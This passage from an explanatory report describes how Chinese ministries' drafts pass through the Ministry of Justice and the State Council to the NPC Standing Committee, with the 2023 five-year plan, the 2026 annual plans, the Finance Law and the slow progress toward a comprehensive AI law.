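The 2001 version of the rules already allowed the Legislative Affairs Office to draft regulations, so it could review its own drafts even before the merger. But the office did not administer any sector, and it reviewed the ministry's drafts on prisons or lawyers as an outside body. Since the merger, the ministry's drafters and reviewers have answered to the same minister and Party group.

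Some safeguards in the Procedures, such as returning a draft to its drafters or consulting them before changing the text, mean little when the ministry reviews its own draft. Joint drafting has a milder form of the same problem. For example, the State Council's 2025 plan assigned the regulation on firms that help companies sell shares to the Ministry of Justice, the Ministry of Finance and the securities regulator. Under the rules on joint drafting, the Minister of Justice would sign the draft submitted for review, and the minister's staff would then examine it.

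There are also checks from outside the ministry. Other ministries can object and take a dispute to the State Council's leaders, the public can comment, and the executive meeting can ask for changes. The revision of the Procedures suggests these checks can work, since the fast track narrowed after the ministry published its draft. But it is unclear whether the public, other ministries, the leaders or the ministry's own staff prompted the change.

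These checks probably work better for some subjects than for others. A regulation on outbound investment affects several economic ministries, so each has a reason to read it closely. A regulation on lawyers or local judicial offices mostly affects people whom the Ministry of Justice itself supervises, and few other ministries have much reason to object on their behalf. The risk of a biased review is therefore greatest in the ministry's traditional fields, where the Legislative Affairs Office used to provide an outside check.

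## How ministries' draft laws reach the National People's Congress

When a ministry wants a new law, the State Council can approve the ministry's draft and submit it as a bill to the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, but it cannot enact the law itself. The legislature then reviews the text again and often changes it.

### From a ministry's draft to a bill

The Procedures mainly concern administrative regulations, but under Article 34 of the State Council's 2017 version, officials also follow them when preparing draft laws. The Chinese term, 参照 ("with reference to"), leaves room for adjustment, and NPC Observer takes it to mean that the Procedures apply to the extent relevant. A ministry drafts the law, the Ministry of Justice reviews and revises it, and the State Council's executive meeting approves it. The official who explained the 2026 revision to Zhang did not mention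 any change to this arrangement.

After the meeting, the Premier signs a bill (议案) rather than an order issuing the text, and the bill has no legal force until the legislature passes it.

The State Council sends most of its bills to the NPCSC. Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the Council of Chairpersons, made up of the NPCSC's chairman, vice-chairmen and secretary-general, decides when a bill goes on the agenda. The NPCSC normally reviews a bill three times before voting, but it can vote after one or two reviews if there is broad agreement.

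Between reviews, the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission (法制工作委员会) does much of the work on the text. A ministry's draft law goes through the Ministry of Justice before it reaches the commission, a step that the cabinet's similarly named Legislative Affairs Office handled until 2018.

After the first review of the Healthcare Security Law, a State Council bill, the commission sent the draft to central government departments, local legislatures, universities and research institutes, and published it for comment. On 3 April 2026, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, a group of legislators that proposes changes to bills, reviewed the draft article by article. Officials from the Ministry of Justice and the two national health agencies concerned attended, according to the committee's report, *关于《中华人民共和国医疗保障法（草案）》修改情况的汇报* (2026). The committee then proposed new provisions on commercial health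 insurance, charitable donations and mutual aid.

By this stage the Ministry of Justice can explain the draft but no longer controls the text. If the State Council did not submit the bill, the ministry may not attend the review. For example, an NPC committee was responsible for the bill on public interest litigation by prosecutors, and the officials who sat in on its review in June 2026 came from that committee and the country's top prosecution office, according to the explanation of the bill's changes.

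Some bills spend years in the legislature. The State Council had submitted the Financial Stability Law by September 2023, and the NPC Standing Committee still listed it as pending in its plan for 2026. The same plan listed the Prisons Law revision as pending, but by September a vice-minister of justice was describing that law as newly revised.

### The NPCSC's five-year plan

The NPCSC adopts a legislative plan for each five-year term and another for each year. Under the Legislation Law, the draft laws in the State Council's annual plan must fit with both.

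The current five-year plan came out on 7 September 2023 and runs to 2028. Such plans require the approval of the Communist Party's central leadership, according to NPC Observer (2023), which published a full translation. The plan has 130 projects in two main categories. Category I contains draft laws that are fairly mature and that the NPCSC expects to receive during the term. Drafts in Category II will follow "when the conditions become ripe". For each project, the NPCSC names the body that will submit the bill or lead the drafting:

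| Body | Category I | Category II | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council alone | 47 | 34 | 81 |
| State Council with the Central Military Commission | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| State Council with an NPC committee | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| NPC committees | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| Council of Chairpersons | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Supreme People's Court | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Other bodies | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All projects | 79 | 51 | 130 |

The State Council is responsible, alone or jointly, for 89 of the 130 projects (68%). Its share is 61% in Category I and 80% in Category II, so its projects are on average further from completion than other bodies' projects.

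The Council of Chairpersons handles many of the laws on how the state works, including the Legislation Law and the State Council's organic law, as well as changes to the Criminal Law. NPC committees have projects in most other fields, including agriculture and charities. The Ministry of Justice does not review these drafts on the State Council's behalf, although NPC bodies can ask for its opinion.

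The five-year plan isn't binding. Zhao Leji, the chairman of the NPCSC, has said the legislature can adjust it as needed. According to NPC Observer, the previous two legislatures reviewed about 75% of Category I projects and 25% of Category II projects, though they did not pass all of the bills they reviewed. At those rates, the current legislature would review about 46 of the State Council's 89 projects.

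Even a Category I project can stall before it becomes a bill. In 2019, officials published two drafts of a law to promote the cultural industry, and the Ministry of Justice and the culture ministry were still revising the text in October 2022. The NPCSC moved the project down to Category II in 2023. It does not appear in the State Council's 2026 plan, even among the draft laws in preparation.

### The two annual plans for 2026

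The Council of Chairpersons approved the legislature's plan for 2026 in principle on 24 December 2025 and amended it on 20 April 2026, three weeks before the State Council published its own plan. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills already under review and 19 for a first review. Three of the 15 had passed by the time the plan came out. The plan also lists preparatory projects, which the committee may take up during the year.

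The State Council's 14 numbered draft laws for 2026, as translated by National Law Review, only partly match the NPC Standing Committee's plan for the year. Eight are among the plan's 19 bills for first review. Five are listed only as preparatory projects: the revisions of the laws on lawyers, customs, earthquakes, and exit and entry, and a new law on managing government offices. The Standing Committee did not name the last one, the revision of the National Defence Mobilisation Law, but it left room for unlisted bills on defence. A numbered place in the State Council's plan doesn't mean that the legislature expects to review the draft that year.

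Needs that arise during the year can also change the order. The NPCSC took up an amendment to the Lawyers Law in June, although its plan listed the law only as a preparatory project. A pilot scheme allowing lawyers from Hong Kong and Macau to practise in nine mainland cities was due to expire on 5 October. NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) judged that this limited amendment was unlikely to be the full revision in the State Council's plan.

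### How many bills the State Council submits

The State Council submitted 60 bills from 2021 to 2025, which suggests that it can submit about 60 in a five-year term, fewer than the number of projects it has in the current plan. The 60 bills do not give a completion rate for the 89 projects, because they span parts of two legislative terms and can include projects outside the five-year plans.

By mid-September 2026, the Ministry of Justice had finished reviewing 37 projects, including both draft laws and administrative regulations, but separate figures for each are not available.

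### The Finance Law

The draft Finance Law, for example, recently completed the State Council's part of the process. Four bodies drafted it: the People's Bank of China (the central bank), the National Financial Regulatory Administration (which supervises banks and insurers), the securities regulator and the foreign exchange administration. Joint drafters have to submit an agreed text, so the four probably settled many of their differences before the Ministry of Justice began its review.

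The Finance Law was not in the 2023 five-year plan of the National People's Congress Standing Committee (NPCSC), which included the Financial Stability Law and revisions of several existing financial laws. The State Council listed it as a numbered project in its 2025 plan but did not submit it that year. A draft for public comment came out on 20 March 2026, according to ADVANT Nctm. The two bodies' annual plans, published on 11 May, put the Finance Law first among the State Council's 14 draft laws and first among the NPCSC's 19 bills for first review.

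The law was on the agenda of the NPCSC's late-June session, which NPC Observer covered. Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, confirmed the submission at a State Council press conference in September. The State Council therefore took about three months to send the draft to the legislature after publishing it. If the comment period lasted the usual 30 days, officials had roughly two months to deal with the comments, complete the review and obtain approval.

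The State Council's executive meeting approved the revision of the law governing the central bank on 21 May, and it also came before the NPCSC in June.

### The comprehensive AI law

China has no national law devoted to artificial intelligence, and the State Council has not submitted a bill for one. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed an AI law among the draft laws in preparation. The 2025 plan omitted it and included only a general commitment to advance legislation on the healthy development of AI.

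The NPCSC has also avoided committing to an AI law. Its five-year plan does not list one, but a paragraph at the end of Category I allows the NPCSC to take up AI legislation when the Party's decisions require it. NPC Observer reads this as giving AI legislation the same priority as a Category I project, without guaranteeing that the NPCSC will consider a bill.

In March 2026, officials were still discussing research on AI legislation. The NPCSC told the annual session of the legislature on 9 March that it would strengthen this research, according to Global Times (2026). Three days later, the justice minister, He Rong, said the country would speed it up, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

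In the preface to the plan it published on 11 May, the State Council went further and promised faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for AI, along with legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. But an AI law is not among the plan's 14 numbered draft laws or the 28 in preparation, so the project formally has a lower status than it had in 2024.

The NPC Standing Committee included AI in its preparatory projects for 2026 as one of several subject areas, without naming a specific law. It asked "relevant parties" (有关方面) to press ahead with research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review depending on circumstances. At the State Council press conference on 27 May, vice-minister Wu Zeng repeated the promise of comprehensive legislation and again spoke of faster research.

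The latest official statement came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the State Council's planning agency. Wang said China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

These statements have become somewhat firmer over the year, but none names a drafting body or gives a date for a bill. The Finance Law, by comparison, had four named drafters more than a year before submission. The Ministry of Justice and the planning agency are both plausible drafters of the AI law because their officials have spoken about it, but that is weak evidence. It might not even be a State Council bill, because in the five-year plan the NPCSC assigned the related Digital Economy Promotion Law to one of the NPC's own committees.

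Scholars have written draft laws of their own, including one from Zhejiang University that Caixin covered in October. These proposals enter the State Council's procedure only if a drafting body adopts them.

There is also disagreement about whether China needs a comprehensive AI law yet. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026) that AI's uses differ so much between industries that separate laws for each field can be more precise. A law covering every use might contain little more than general principles. Zhi would hold off on a comprehensive law until legislators better understand the technology, its uses and the existing rules.

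In the same article, Dai Xin of Peking University Law School favoured a framework law that would identify the values and interests the whole industry has to take into account, and settle which bodies decide which questions and by what procedure. Such a law would partly avoid Zhi's objection, since it would not have to regulate each use of AI in detail. But it would have to divide powers among ministries, and the Ministry of Justice might have to mediate if they disagreed.

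AI provisions have become law by another route. Zhi noted that legislators added some to the Cybersecurity Law when they revised it. The five-year plan assigned that revision to the Council of Chairpersons rather than the State Council.

Most of the more specific requirements are in departmental rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and "deep synthesis", which covers synthetic images, audio and other media. Ministries issue such rules on their own authority under a separate procedure, the State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* (2017), so these rules did not need the Ministry of Justice's review or an executive meeting's approval. The Ministry of Justice can examine them once ministries file them with the State Council. Zhi wants to move the requirements on registering algorithms, transparency and safety assessments into higher-ranking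 legislation. If the State Council did this through an administrative regulation or a bill of its own, the Ministry of Justice would review the text before it took effect.
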